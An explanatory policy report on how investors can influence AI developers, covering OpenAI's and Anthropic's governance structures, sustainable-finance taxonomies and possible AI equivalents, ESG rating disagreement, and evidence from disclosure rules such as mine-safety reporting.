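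The change also makes it harder to compare votes across years. Suppose five AI proposals get 30% support each and five others get 10%, for an average of 20%. If companies leave out the five popular ones the next year, average support falls to 10% even though no shareholder has changed their mind. Anyone comparing the years would need to track the proposals that companies left out as well as the votes.

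### What OpenAI's investors did without votes

OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him five days later, as investors wanted, without a shareholder vote. The nonprofit board controlled the company, and its directors had no duty to increase investors' profits. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, the board dismissed Altman because it had lost confidence in him. Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who owned valuable equity, all campaigned for his return. Two of the three directors who had fired him resigned.

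The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't run OpenAI without money, computing power and staff. Former directors have since testified that Altman misled them, Fortune (2026) reports. Their complaint is about honesty, and the episode does not show investors overruling a decision about a dangerous model. However, Fan and Nguyen, in a law-review article on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, link the crisis to OpenAI's unusual structure, which the company had justified on grounds of safety. The investors' influence is also hard to separate from that of the staff, since both stood to lose money if the company collapsed.

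In 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, under a contract that allowed the investment to shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. That October, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the directors. OpenAI had earlier planned to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped that plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

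OpenAI also wanted to restructure for its own reasons, so the deadline may have affected the timing more than the decision. But the contract shows that an investor can make $20 billion conditional on a governance change by a set date. An investor that wanted a safety condition instead would have to care enough about it to risk losing the deal to a less demanding investor.

Altman gave safety as a reason when he announced that OpenAI would postpone its stock-market listing to 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The delay may also hold up Amazon's remaining $35 billion, which makes his explanation somewhat more believable. But OpenAI later accepted a lower valuation than the one it first sought in private, so it may also have feared a disappointing price. Staying private also lets it avoid quarterly reports and public shareholder resolutions. The advice OpenAI got from its bankers before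 the announcement would help to tell these motives apart. OpenAI's spending on computing was still rising in October, so the postponed listing did not amount to a slowdown.

### Who controls Anthropic

During OpenAI's crisis, worried investors and clients asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing its structure, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that she could see it happening.

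Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, none of whom has a financial interest in the company. The trust owns a single share, which pays nothing and which it can't sell, but which lets it elect and remove directors. In late 2023 it chose one of the five directors. Its trustees now include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

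Anthropic told investors that the trust can elect a majority of the company's board, which means four of the seven directors. Details in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* show that this majority is less secure than it sounds.

| Who | What they can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | Elect and remove three directors, and nominate a fourth | Dismiss the chief executive or take everyday decisions |
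| The seven founders | Cast 50.1% of the votes on the other three directors and on shareholder proposals | Elect or remove the trust's own three directors |
| The board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control | Block the appointment or removal of the fourth director | Remove the trust's own three directors |
| Other shareholders | Cast most of the remaining 49.9% of the votes | Win any vote that the founders oppose |

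Suppose the trust's three directors on Anthropic's board want to delay a model and the three elected by the founders want to release it. The remaining director decides. The trust can't install someone the founders' committee rejects, or remove a director the committee wants to keep. So the trust can obstruct the founders, but it needs their cooperation to be sure of a majority. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, likewise thinks the trust can hold Anthropic to account only to a limited extent.

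The founders' voting power also far exceeds their stake. They own about 10% of the company, Khaleej Times reports, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists their holdings as nearly equal. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* explains that a majority of the seven founders decides how to cast their 50.1% of the votes. Four founders who together own less than 6% of the shares can therefore decide every general vote. The founders can also vote their ordinary shares. If these make up a tenth of that class, the seven together have about 55% of the votes.

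Selling new shares usually weakens founders' control of a company, but Anthropic's founders will keep the same share of the votes however many shares the company sells, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Investors who want a say must negotiate it by contract before they invest. Strategic partners, such as the cloud and chip companies, mostly hold a class of shares with no ordinary votes.

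The founders' special share will disappear once most of them have left. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then split into three groups with three-year terms, so shareholders can replace only about a third of it each year. That makes a hostile takeover slower and more expensive, but it also slows investors who want to replace a board they think is reckless.

Shareholders may also be able to get around the trust. TIME reported in 2024 that a large enough majority of them could rewrite its rules without the trustees' consent. Israel answered that Amazon and Google could not exploit this, because they held no voting shares. How reliable the trust is depends partly on whether the listed company's charter still allows such a vote, and whether the founders' 50.1% counts towards it.

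### Letters to companies about to list

In October 2026, Mark Levine, who oversees New York City's pension funds, wrote to Dario Amodei urging him to postpone Anthropic's listing until the company had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of its work. CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO* puts the funds' exposure to Anthropic at $7 million, about 0.0004% of a $2 trillion company. Anthropic published its prospectus 11 days later and listed in November.

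Levine had little to bargain with, and the funds would soon be unable to avoid investing in Anthropic. They track the Russell 3000, which would soon include the company, and would then become shareholders automatically, as his office explained in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*. Investors as a group have some leverage before a listing because the company wants their money, but they have less afterwards, when the company has the money and the founders have the votes.

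The postponement he requested might have had mixed effects. Without the proceeds, Anthropic would have had over $100 billion less to spend on scaling or safety. But the postponement would have delayed its duties to the public as a listed company. Gadinis expects those duties, and investors' questions, to make much more information public.

Shortly before trading began, officials from five Democratic-led states also pressed Anthropic to be more transparent and to explain how it could warn of catastrophe while preparing to list, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* (2026). The report appeared on November 18, the day Anthropic was due to set its share price, which left the company little time to do more than answer questions, let alone redesign its board.

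On the same day, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, said in a statement that Anthropic is not a safe AI company. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) lists Oliver Hart, one of the three economists who compared exit with voice, among the signatories. The signatories accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors while weakening its commitments, including its pledge to pause, which it dropped in February.

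Investors still bought the shares eagerly the next day. Either most buyers didn't believe the warnings, or they thought the profits were worth the risk. Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist, had said investors would demand a large discount if the safety claims were true, but there was no sign of one. Anthropic's training delay of November 30 is poor evidence that the November letters had any effect, because its prospectus had already disclosed a delay.

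SpaceX received a similar letter before its listing. Thirteen state financial officers, led by the Council of Institutional Investors, asked it for stronger shareholder protections, according to The Indian Panorama's *Comptroller Lierman Joins Coalition of 13 State Financial Officers*. Musk still kept his majority of the votes. Both listings had plenty of other buyers, so the officials could not threaten to make them fail. They might do better to approach the banks and large funds that negotiate with a company months before it lists, and ask for one specific term.

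### Protection from which owners?

Founders defend this kind of control by arguing that ordinary shareholders would sacrifice the mission for money. Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, whose directors might have distrusted Elon Musk but had a duty to shareholders to sell because he offered so much more than the company was worth. A public benefit corporation can weigh other interests. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warns investors it may delay or abandon business opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. But if a six-month delay costs billions, impatient shareholders with enough votes could replace the directors who ordered it.

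But Levine and the state officials wanted more caution, and the founders' 50.1% can defeat them just as easily. The arrangement protects safety only as long as the founders or the trustees want more safety than the shareholders do. Shareholders in a Delaware public benefit corporation can sue directors who fail to balance its purposes, and at a listed company they need at most $2 million of shares to do so. But courts give directors wide discretion, and there is no agreed measure of benefit to humanity. People outside the company who bear the risk can't bring such a suit unless they buy shares.

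There is little experience by which to judge companies that give guardians of a mission the power to override investors. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School have studied such companies, and Fortune counts only three ever, one of which it says failed spectacularly. OpenAI had its crisis in 2023, and Anthropic has only just listed. Having a trust in place did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause. The structure has also left Anthropic free to delay training, but its shares rose when it announced the November delay, so it did not need protection from angry investors. As Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says, the real test comes when the public benefit is costly.

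A developer could protect its mission from shareholders who want it to move faster while still giving a say to those who want more caution. It might allow the holders of a majority of non-founder shares to order an outside safety review or a longer test, but not to shorten either. Rivals might buy shares to slow the company down, so the rule would have to exclude them and cap the length of any delay. The founders would also have to agree to the rule, and they are most likely to agree while they still need the investors' money.

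## Classifying investments: sustainable-finance taxonomies and versions for AI

Investors who can't outvote a developer's founders can still choose what to fund, but they need a way to identify responsible spending. In environmental finance, several governments have written official lists of criteria for this purpose, known as taxonomies. A taxonomy gives companies, lenders and funds a shared definition but doesn't forbid anything, so it changes behaviour only if enough of them want to fund whatever meets that definition. A taxonomy for AI could similarly define a responsible training run.

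### How the EU Taxonomy works

The EU Taxonomy, which became law in 2020, classifies economic activities, such as making steel or running a data centre, rather than whole companies. Bruegel's *How to improve the European Union’s sustainable finance framework* (2025), a policy brief from a Brussels think tank, lists four conditions that an activity must meet to count as sustainable:

1. It contributes substantially to at least one of six environmental objectives. These are slowing climate change, adapting to it, protecting water, reusing materials, preventing pollution and protecting ecosystems.
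2. It does no significant harm to the other objectives.
3. The company meets minimum social safeguards, which mainly concern human rights and labour.
4. The activity meets technical screening criteria, which are detailed tests that turn words such as "substantially" and "significant" into something a company can check.

Under the European Union's regulation, these criteria should contain numerical thresholds where possible, rest on conclusive scientific evidence and be easy to verify. The harm test covers a product's manufacture, use and disposal.

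Companies covered by the law report what share of their turnover, capital spending and operating spending relates to activities that qualify. An activity is "eligible" if the taxonomy has criteria for it, and "aligned" if it meets them. The table applies this to an invented cloud company.

| Activity | Turnover | Capital spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre A | €200 million | €240 million | Meets all the criteria |
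| Data centre B | €300 million | €60 million | Efficient, but can't prove that it meets the water criteria |
| Accounting software | €500 million | €100 million | No criteria exist |
| Total | €1,000 million | €400 million | |

Half of the company's turnover is eligible, but only 20% is aligned. The aligned share of its capital spending is 60%, which suggests that aligned turnover will grow. Data centre B contributes nothing to either aligned share, even if it meets nine out of ten criteria. If the company had no procedures for dealing with human-rights abuses, data centre A would not count either, and both aligned shares would fall to zero.

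### What data centres have to do

The taxonomy already covers AI through data centres. To count as sustainable under the criteria adopted in 2021, a data centre must follow the energy-saving practices in a European code of conduct, have an independent party check this at least every three years, and avoid refrigerants that warm the climate too much. The European Commission's March 2026 draft *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/2139* (2026) proposed updating the criteria for information technology to match newer EU law on fluorinated gases, which include many refrigerants. None of these criteria concern the models that run in the building, so a data centre could count as sustainable even if it were used to train a model that helps criminals break into hospitals.

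The EU is introducing a separate rating scheme for data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment. According to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026), each site will get a public label by August 15, 2027, with classes for energy and water efficiency. The scheme does not limit how much energy or water a site uses, and the label will not show the site's total electricity use.

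A site can earn a good efficiency class while its energy use grows rapidly. The usual measure of energy efficiency divides a site's total power by the power that reaches its computers. If a site uses 120 megawatts to supply 100 megawatts of computing, its ratio is 1.2. If it later uses 330 megawatts to supply 300, the ratio improves to 1.1 while consumption almost triples. Outsiders can't easily track this growth, because the EU keeps most data on individual sites confidential. *EU's AI Data Center Boom Threatens Climate Targets As Energy Demand Soars* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Amazon and others lobbied for that secrecy. Investigate Europe and its partners had to estimate the emissions of about 2,900 active and planned sites from satellite images, planning documents and other sources.

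The Commission plans to set minimum standards for new and refitted data centres. Mondaq's *Data Centres* (2026) reports that a consultation on the standards is open until December 14 and that the Commission expects to adopt them in the second quarter of 2027. The Commission collected data first, then designed the ratings, and then turned to minimum standards. An AI scheme could follow the same order, which would let its designers see how developers perform before setting a threshold.

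### Whether the taxonomy moved money

The taxonomy is supposed to work through demand. Financial advisers in the EU must ask clients whether they prefer sustainable investments. If many do, funds will look for assets that qualify, and companies will change their spending to supply them. Bruegel found few signs of this in the markets for bonds and investment funds.

Of the green bonds that EU companies had issued since the taxonomy took effect, 2,362 were outstanding at the end of 2024. Money raised through a green bond must go to environmental projects, but only 163 of these bonds, worth about €111 billion, funded activities aligned with the taxonomy. Sales of aligned bonds fell from €40 billion in 2022 to €34 billion in 2023 and €29 billion in 2024. Aligned bonds made up an estimated 0.5% to 0.7% of all bonds that EU companies issued.

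Funds were just as cautious about committing to taxonomy-aligned activities. Of the 973 funds in the EU's strictest sustainability class, 363 promised to put some of their money into environmentally sustainable investments. Those 363 committed an average of only 3% of their assets to taxonomy-aligned activities, and more than half of them committed none.

One reason is that a fund that requires alignment has few investments to choose from. Large listed European companies earned only 10.5% of their revenue from aligned activities on average. A clean-energy fund with 66% alignment lost 23% in 2023, when interest rates rose sharply, while a climate-themed fund with 17% alignment gained 21%.

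The taxonomy also seems to have rewarded companies that were already green. Utilities issued 79% of the aligned green bonds from non-financial companies, and more than half of those utilities already had over 80% of their generating capacity in renewables. Many would probably have built more wind and solar farms even without the taxonomy.

The Commission's figures look better. The Brussels Times' *EU taxonomy overhaul clears €1.2 trillion in green investments for scrutiny* reports €1.2 trillion of capital investment in aligned activities since 2021. But this total counts aligned investment whether or not the taxonomy caused it, so a wind farm planned in 2018 would count too. The European Commission's March draft says that aligned turnover and capital spending rose significantly between the first and second years of reporting. It also says that companies had been reporting far too little aligned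 activity because they couldn't prove that they met every criterion, so better paperwork could explain part of the rise.

Bruegel's figures make a large effect through green bonds or funds unlikely. They can't rule out a smaller one, because Bruegel didn't compare companies under the rules with similar companies outside them.

### What simpler rules do to the evidence

The EU has since eased the taxonomy's reporting requirements. In July 2025, the Commission adopted changes that cut the number of figures to report by about 64% for non-financial companies and 89% for financial ones, according to WPK's *Sustainability delegated act on the Taxonomy Regulation in the Official Journal* (2026). Companies can also skip assessing activities that together make up less than 10% of their turnover, capital spending or operating spending, according to HSF Kramer's *Omnibus update EU Taxonomy Delegated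 Act enters into force*. A February 2026 law then limited mandatory reporting to companies with more than €450 million in turnover and more than 1,000 employees.

On November 26, 2026, the Commission also adopted simpler screening criteria. For example, companies will be able to use a valid environmental permit to show that they meet the water criteria, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *EU förenklar taxonomin*. It dropped the criteria on chemicals for some transport and service activities because companies don't always know which chemicals are involved. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can still object. Miljö & Utveckling's *9 nyheter på EU:s hållbarhetsagenda* reports that if neither objects, the new criteria will apply from January 1, 2028.

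If data centre B has such a permit, the invented company's aligned turnover could rise from 20% to 50% in 2028 without B using any less water. Finding out whether conduct has changed therefore requires measuring water use rather than alignment.

The narrower reporting duty gives researchers a legal threshold to study. If companies just below it stop reporting and then cut their green investment more than similar companies just above it, reporting had probably kept that investment higher.

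### Companies in transition

An activity either qualifies as sustainable or doesn't, which makes it hard to reward a polluting company for improving. The EU regulation makes an exception for "transitional" activities that have no feasible low-carbon alternative. Their emissions must match the best performance in their industry, and they must not hold back cleaner alternatives or lock in carbon-heavy equipment. But a transitional activity counts as taxonomy-aligned, just as a wind farm does, and Bruegel thinks this confuses people about what alignment means.

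Singapore's taxonomy, which its central bank launched in 2023, has an amber category between green and ineligible. Amber covers activities that are moving towards the green standard within a set period, and activities that cut emissions in the short term but lose their amber status on a set date. Bruegel recommends a similar traffic-light system for the EU, with a red category for harmful activities.

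An amber category for AI might include a developer that gives outside testers 10 days with each new model and has a binding plan to raise that to 30 days within a year. The category would need a firm end date, because otherwise a developer could remain in transition indefinitely. The EU's best-in-industry rule would suit AI poorly, since a careless developer would qualify if its competitors were even more careless.

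Companies can also borrow through sustainability-linked bonds. They may spend the money on anything, but the interest rate rises if they miss an agreed target. EU companies issued €118 billion of these bonds between 2021 and 2024. Most of the bonds with greenhouse-gas targets covered only part of the company's emissions, and the penalties tended to be small. An AI version could easily have the same weaknesses. On a $10 billion bond, a penalty of 25 basis points would cost a developer $25 million a year, which is less than the $60 million gap in the testing example from the first section. Covering that gap would take a penalty of 60 basis points.

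### Classification schemes for AI

Tomei and colleagues offer a starting point for an AI taxonomy. Besides computing spending and adversarial tests, the two disclosures described in the first section, they list five areas in which developers could publish standard information:

- where training data come from, and how the developer protects personal information
- energy use
- how the developer wants its models to behave, and how it trains them to do so
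- how well people can explain a model's decisions
- what the developer releases as open source, and how others might misuse it

None of the seven has a threshold. A developer that spent 1% of its computing budget on safety would satisfy the disclosure on computing as fully as one that spent 20%. Tomei and colleagues define a risk area as an area of uncertainty that need not be bad, so their list isn't meant to separate good developers from bad ones. They refer to some existing standards, including ISO/IEC 27001, which companies can be certified against, but that certificate covers how a company manages information security, not what its models can do.

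Developers may object that such disclosures would reveal trade secrets. Tomei and colleagues point to drug companies, which tell investors about their trial methods, regulatory milestones and scientific uncertainties without publishing proprietary formulas. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to publish how it tests a model but not how it trained it.

Other guidance gives investors questions to ask. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and the fund manager Alphinity have written a framework to help investors examine how companies use and oversee AI. Norway's sovereign wealth fund has published its expectations of company boards. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asks multinational companies in its guidelines to look for harm connected with their business, prevent or reduce it, and report on what they have done. To meet the EU Taxonomy's minimum safeguards,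 a company must have procedures that follow the OECD guidelines, but a company with those procedures can still cause harm.

| Scheme | What it covers | Does it have a pass mark? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Taxonomy | An economic activity | Yes, and the activity must meet every criterion |
| Singapore's taxonomy | An economic activity | Yes, with separate criteria for green and amber |
| EU data-centre rating | A site | No, each site gets a class |
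| Tomei and colleagues' list | A developer and its models | No |
| CSIRO and Alphinity's framework | A company | No, investors reach their own judgement |
| OECD guidelines | A company's procedures | Not by themselves |

Questions suit a fast-changing field because an investor can ask different ones next year. But two investors may draw opposite conclusions from the same answers, and a lender can't easily write "gave satisfactory answers" into a loan agreement. Bonds and index funds need criteria that are closer to pass-or-fail.

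### Drafting a criterion for a training run

Suppose a taxonomy for AI follows the EU's structure. A training run of at least 10²⁶ FLOP would count as responsible if it met three conditions:

1. The developer spends at least 10% of the run's computing bill on safety work for it.
2. With its safeguards on, the finished model completes no more than 1% of a fixed set of serious hacking tasks set by outside testers.
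3. The developer has procedures for reporting incidents and for protecting staff who raise concerns.

Larkfield, a fictional developer, spends $10 billion in a year. Both of its large models pass the hacking test, and it has the right procedures, so the result depends on its safety spending.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing bill | $3 billion | $2 billion |
| Safety spending needed | $300 million | $200 million |
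| Safety work on this run alone | $200 million | $80 million |

Larkfield also spends $250 million on safety work that serves the whole company, such as protecting its networks and monitoring its models. The criterion has no rule for dividing this money between the runs.

| How Larkfield divides the $250 million | Run A's safety spending | Run B's safety spending | Share of Larkfield's total spending that counts as responsible |
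|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 6.7% (fails) | 4% (fails) | 0% |
| In proportion to computing bills | 11.7% (passes) | 9% (fails) | 30% |
| Half to each run | 10.8% (passes) | 10.3% (passes) | 50% |

Larkfield does the same safety work in all three cases, but a change in bookkeeping lets half of its spending count as responsible. The taxonomy could require the proportional method, but some kinds of safety can't be divided between training runs. For example, thieves could steal both models through a weak office network, regardless of which run had the larger testing budget. Security is better as a condition for the whole company, and the condition should require outsiders to try to break in, not just check that Larkfield has a security policy.

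Relabelling is another problem. Under the proportional method, run B is $20 million short. Training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful, so Larkfield could move $20 million of that work from its capability budget to its safety budget. The whole $2 billion run would then count as responsible, though the relabelled sum equals only 1% of its computing bill. Anthropic's rule that such mixed work counts as capability work would make this harder. But someone outside Larkfield would have to inspect the work, and researchers often disagree about what a project is for.

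The thresholds would also go out of date. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given capability every year. The EU's latest revision will have taken more than 21 months from its draft in March 2026 to taking effect in January 2028. If an AI criterion took as long, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP at the time of the draft would need only about 2.9 × 10²⁵ when the criterion took effect, so the criterion would not cover it. The hacking tasks would also become outdated as attackers found new methods and developers learned what was on the test.

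Frequent updates would solve that problem but create uncertainty for investors. Someone who buys a ten-year bond to fund a responsible training run wants to know that the run will still count as responsible next year. One solution is to apply new thresholds only to later runs and let each existing run keep the status it had when the investor paid for it. A run should lose that status if its model turns out to be dangerous.

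Even if nobody cheated and the thresholds stayed current, the criterion would reward scaling, because when a run passes, its whole computing bill counts as responsible, not only the safety work. Suppose Larkfield uses the proportional method and then doubles both run A's computing bill and the $350 million of safety spending assigned to it. The responsible share of its total spending rises from 30% to about 45%. An investor who wanted to slow scaling would also need the criterion to cap the size of the run. Counting only the safety work would remove most of this bias, and Larkfield's share before the doubling would be 5.3%.

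Bonds can make a developer look even better than it is. Bruegel gives the example of a company with only 5% of its revenue taxonomy-aligned. Its shares count as 5% aligned, but its green bond counts as 100% aligned because the company may spend the proceeds only on qualifying activities. Larkfield could sell a $530 million "AI safety bond" to pay for safety work it had already planned, then spend the $530 million this frees up on training. The bond would finance additional safety work only if the contract required Larkfield to spend more on safety than it had planned.

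### Safety-washing

Larkfield's relabelling is an example of safety-washing. A developer can do this without saying anything false, since instruction training may well make its model somewhat safer. It can also publish only the tests its model passes, or decide that an awkward product falls outside its rules, as xAI did with its coding model. The Center for AI Safety made a broader accusation of this kind against Anthropic in its November statement. To establish safety-washing, an outsider must show that a developer's conduct is worse than its claims would lead a reasonable investor to believe.

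An official label could make safety-washing more profitable, because developers could earn the label by exaggerating how safe they are. Requiring stricter proof could help, but it can also exclude careful developers. Similarly, companies under the EU Taxonomy underreported their aligned activity when the proof was too complicated.

| Who gets the label | Careful developers with the label | Careless developers with the label | Share of labelled developers that are careful |
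|---|---|---|---|
| Only careful developers | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| Half of the careless ones also get it | 4 | 3 | 57% |
| Half of the careful ones also fail to prove their case | 2 | 3 | 40% |

In the last row, an investor who invests only in labelled developers does no better than one who picks developers at random. Anyone who runs a label should therefore investigate a sample of the developers they rejected as well as those they accepted.

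It also matters who checks developers' safety claims. Tomei and colleagues expect insurance to make safety-washing less attractive. An insurer that believes a false claim charges too little and pays for the mistake later, so it has a reason to look closely. By contrast, a certifier whose clients are the developers it certifies may lose business by being strict.

### Why raters disagree

Private rating agencies already score companies on ESG criteria, and they often disagree about the same company. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon, economists who study these ratings, distinguish three sources of disagreement. Raters may consider different topics, measure the same topic differently, or give the topics different weights. For example, a rater of AI developers might leave out computer security, or include it but give it little weight.

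Differences in measurement are harder to notice, because two raters can use the same name for different things. In this invented example, both score "outside testing".

| Developer | Test reports published | Days outside testers had before release |
|---|---|---|
| X | 12 | 5 |
| Y | 6 | 15 |
| Z | 2 | 40 |

A rater that counts reports ranks X first and Z last, and a rater that counts testing days ranks them the other way round. X and Z can each advertise the rating that favours them, and each attracts the funds that follow that rater, so neither has a clear reason to change. If Y wants a better score, it can't tell whether to write more reports or give testers more time.

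Averaging the two ratings wouldn't help much, because all three developers would tie. Agreement between raters wouldn't prove them right either, because they might all rely on the same documents from the developers.

Raters may also be measuring different things. Bruegel objects that many ESG ratings don't measure both a company's effects on society and the effects of social and environmental problems on its finances. The difference could be large for AI. In the testing example from the first section, a rating that covered only financial risk to shareholders would leave out the $8 billion of damage to everyone else, and it would improve if the developer persuaded legislators to limit its liability.

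A government could end the disagreement by imposing one official definition, but every fund and lender would share its mistakes. If the definition counted test reports, the whole market would reward X. The government could reduce that danger by making developers publish the measurements behind the label, including the number of reports and the days of testing, so that investors who thought the definition was wrong could rank the developers again.

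## What disclosure rules changed in other industries

If AI developers had to publish how many days outsiders spent testing each model, investors could use the figure to rank developers, but developers might not allow more testing. Governments have long required companies to publish information about their finances, food, pollution and workplaces. Some of these rules changed what companies did, while others mostly added paperwork.

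### From a published fact to a change in conduct

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, examine 18 disclosure rules and describe how they work as an "action cycle". A company publishes information, readers change their choices because of it, and the company notices and changes its conduct. For a rule to reduce a risk in this way, five things have to go right:

1. The information is accurate.
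2. Somebody reads and understands it.
3. That reader can act on it, for example by buying from another company.
4. The company notices and loses something it cares about.
5. Improving is the company's cheapest way to avoid the loss.

If each of these had an independent 80% chance of going right, all five would go right about 33% of the time.

A rule can also change behaviour without achieving its purpose. Fung and colleagues imagine shoppers who read nutrition labels and switch to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat. The labels would change what people bought without reducing heart disease.

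People mostly use information that fits the way they already make decisions. Los Angeles County makes restaurants display a hygiene grade of A, B or C at the entrance. The grade combines about 100 criteria, and diners see it when they choose where to eat. US employers must provide data sheets on hazardous chemicals in the workplace, but one study found that workers understood only about 60% of the contents. Even a worker who understands the sheet may be unable to change jobs or persuade a manager to use a different chemical.

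The table gives Fung and colleagues' judgement of how well six kinds of information fit into readers' decisions.

| Information | Where readers find it | Fit with their decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant hygiene grades | At the entrance | High |
| Company accounts | Online, or through brokers and other intermediaries | High |
| Banks' mortgage lending by race, income and area | Online and at the lender | Moderate to high |
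| Nutrition facts | On the package | High for some shoppers, low for others |
| Factories' toxic releases | Online | Low |
| Death rates after heart surgery | Online and in the news | Low |

Few mortgage applicants look up a bank's lending record. Mortgage disclosure data mattered because community groups used them to document racial discrimination and then bargained with the banks. Disclosure can therefore have an effect even when the people at risk don't read the information themselves.

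### Toxic releases

The Toxics Release Inventory, created under a 1986 US law, requires factories to report how much of each listed chemical they release every year. People looking for a home seldom see these figures and would struggle to work out the health risk from them. But environmental groups and regulators can use them. Fung and colleagues report that companies promised to cut pollution after bad publicity, embarrassing demonstrations and discontent among their own staff. Neighbours quietly moving away would have put much less pressure on these companies, because the factories would have lost nothing.

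It is hard to tell from the inventory how much pollution the rule prevented. In 2007 there was still no systematic audit of the reports, according to the policy brief *Transparency Policies* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2007). The inventory also lacked a simple measure that accounted for each chemical's toxicity and how many people it reached.

If a factory replaces 1,000 pounds of a solvent with 100 pounds of a chemical that does 20 times as much harm per pound, its reported releases fall by 90% but the harm doubles. To estimate the rule's effect, a researcher would have to weight each chemical by its toxicity and compare the reports with independent measurements of air and water.

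### Mine safety: the same facts in a different place

In April 2010, a disaster at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a mine safety clause to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks and financial markets. The clause required SEC-registered companies to include their US mines' safety records in their quarterly and annual reports. Most also had to file a separate notice within four business days of receiving an imminent danger order, which requires miners to leave the affected part of a mine. Companies had to report all this even when it was too minor to matter to investors.

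Almost all of this information was already public. The federal mine-safety agency had published inspection results and injuries on its website since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. The law mainly changed where the information appeared, so any effect on safety must have come from that change.

In *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) estimated that effect with a difference-in-differences design, comparing mines owned by 151 SEC-registered companies with mines whose owners did not have to report. The data on violations cover 2,726 reporting mines and 23,533 others between 2002 and 2013.

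| Outcome | Change at reporting mines compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Citations for safety violations, per hour of inspection | −11% |
| Serious injuries, per hour worked | −13% |
| Coal produced, per hour worked | −7.1% |

The figure for injuries is the most important, because a company can dispute an inspector's citation. Christensen and colleagues counted only injuries that are hard to hide, namely those that caused death, permanent disability or at least a week's absence. By one of their estimates, the rule prevented about one such injury a year for every 500 full-time workers.

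As safety improved, productivity fell, which raised coal mines' labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. (The paper's abstract and Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* give 0.9% as the fall in productivity itself, but the paper's calculations show otherwise.) The study can't show whether the extra safety was worth the lost output.

Christensen and colleagues tested several other explanations. Citations for minor violations, which companies did not have to report, fell too, which suggests that inspectors had not started to classify serious violations as minor ones. Companies also did not become more likely to sell their most dangerous mines to private owners. Closures may have contributed a little, since reporting companies became somewhat more likely than other owners to shut the mines with the most injuries.

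Public anger after the disaster is harder to rule out, because it may have put more pressure on well-known listed companies than on private ones. A 2006 law that Congress passed after similar accidents offers a partial test, because it applied to every mine. Reporting and non-reporting mines responded to that law in much the same way, which suggests anger alone doesn't explain the gap after 2010. But other changes that affected listed mining companies in 2010 could still account for part of the result.

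### Why the place of publication mattered

The agency's website listed violations mine by mine, often under the name of a subsidiary. The Jim Bridger coal mine in Wyoming, for example, belonged mostly to PacifiCorp, which Warren Buffett's conglomerate, Berkshire Hathaway, owned through an energy company. An investor who wanted Berkshire's safety record would have had to trace all its mines and add up their violations. After 2010, Berkshire's annual report listed them in one table. Top managers also had to certify such reports, which made it harder for them to claim that they hadn't known about the violations.

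Share prices suggest that investors had overlooked the website. Before the rule, prices did not measurably react when the agency posted an imminent danger order there. Under the rule, the owner's shares fell by an average of 0.70% relative to the market over the five trading days that began with the order. A company's first notice had the largest effect, a fall of about 2% in two days, as one would expect if investors learned something new from it. The evidence is not very strong, however, because even if the rule had made no difference to investors' reactions, a gap this large between the two periods would still occur by chance 5% to 10% of the time.

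Mutual funds also cut their holdings in a company by 0.7% more in quarters when the agency posted an order, and by a further 0.9% if the company also had to file a notice. Funds with a declared social aim cut theirs by about 16% more than other funds did. But they owned only about 0.3% of the average company, and Christensen and colleagues think the funds' sales were probably too small to explain the whole fall in share prices.

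A rough calculation suggests that managers had reasons to improve safety besides protecting the share price. On average, a notice lowered the share price by 0.41% over two days, or $41 million for a company worth $10 billion. Each company filed about one notice every three years, so the expected loss for a company of that size is about $14 million a year. If better safety prevented 13% of the notices, it would save shareholders less than $2 million a year, while the extra labour on $1 billion of coal sales would cost $9 million.

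The calculation leaves out fines, compensation and any reaction to the violations in the quarterly reports, so it understates the benefit of improving. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that embarrassment, or the need to sign off on the figures every quarter, also mattered, though the study could not measure those motives.

Research on Russian companies also suggests that the effect of disclosure depends on its audience. Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales found that British and American press coverage of corporate governance abuses made reform more likely, but Russian press coverage of the same abuses did not.

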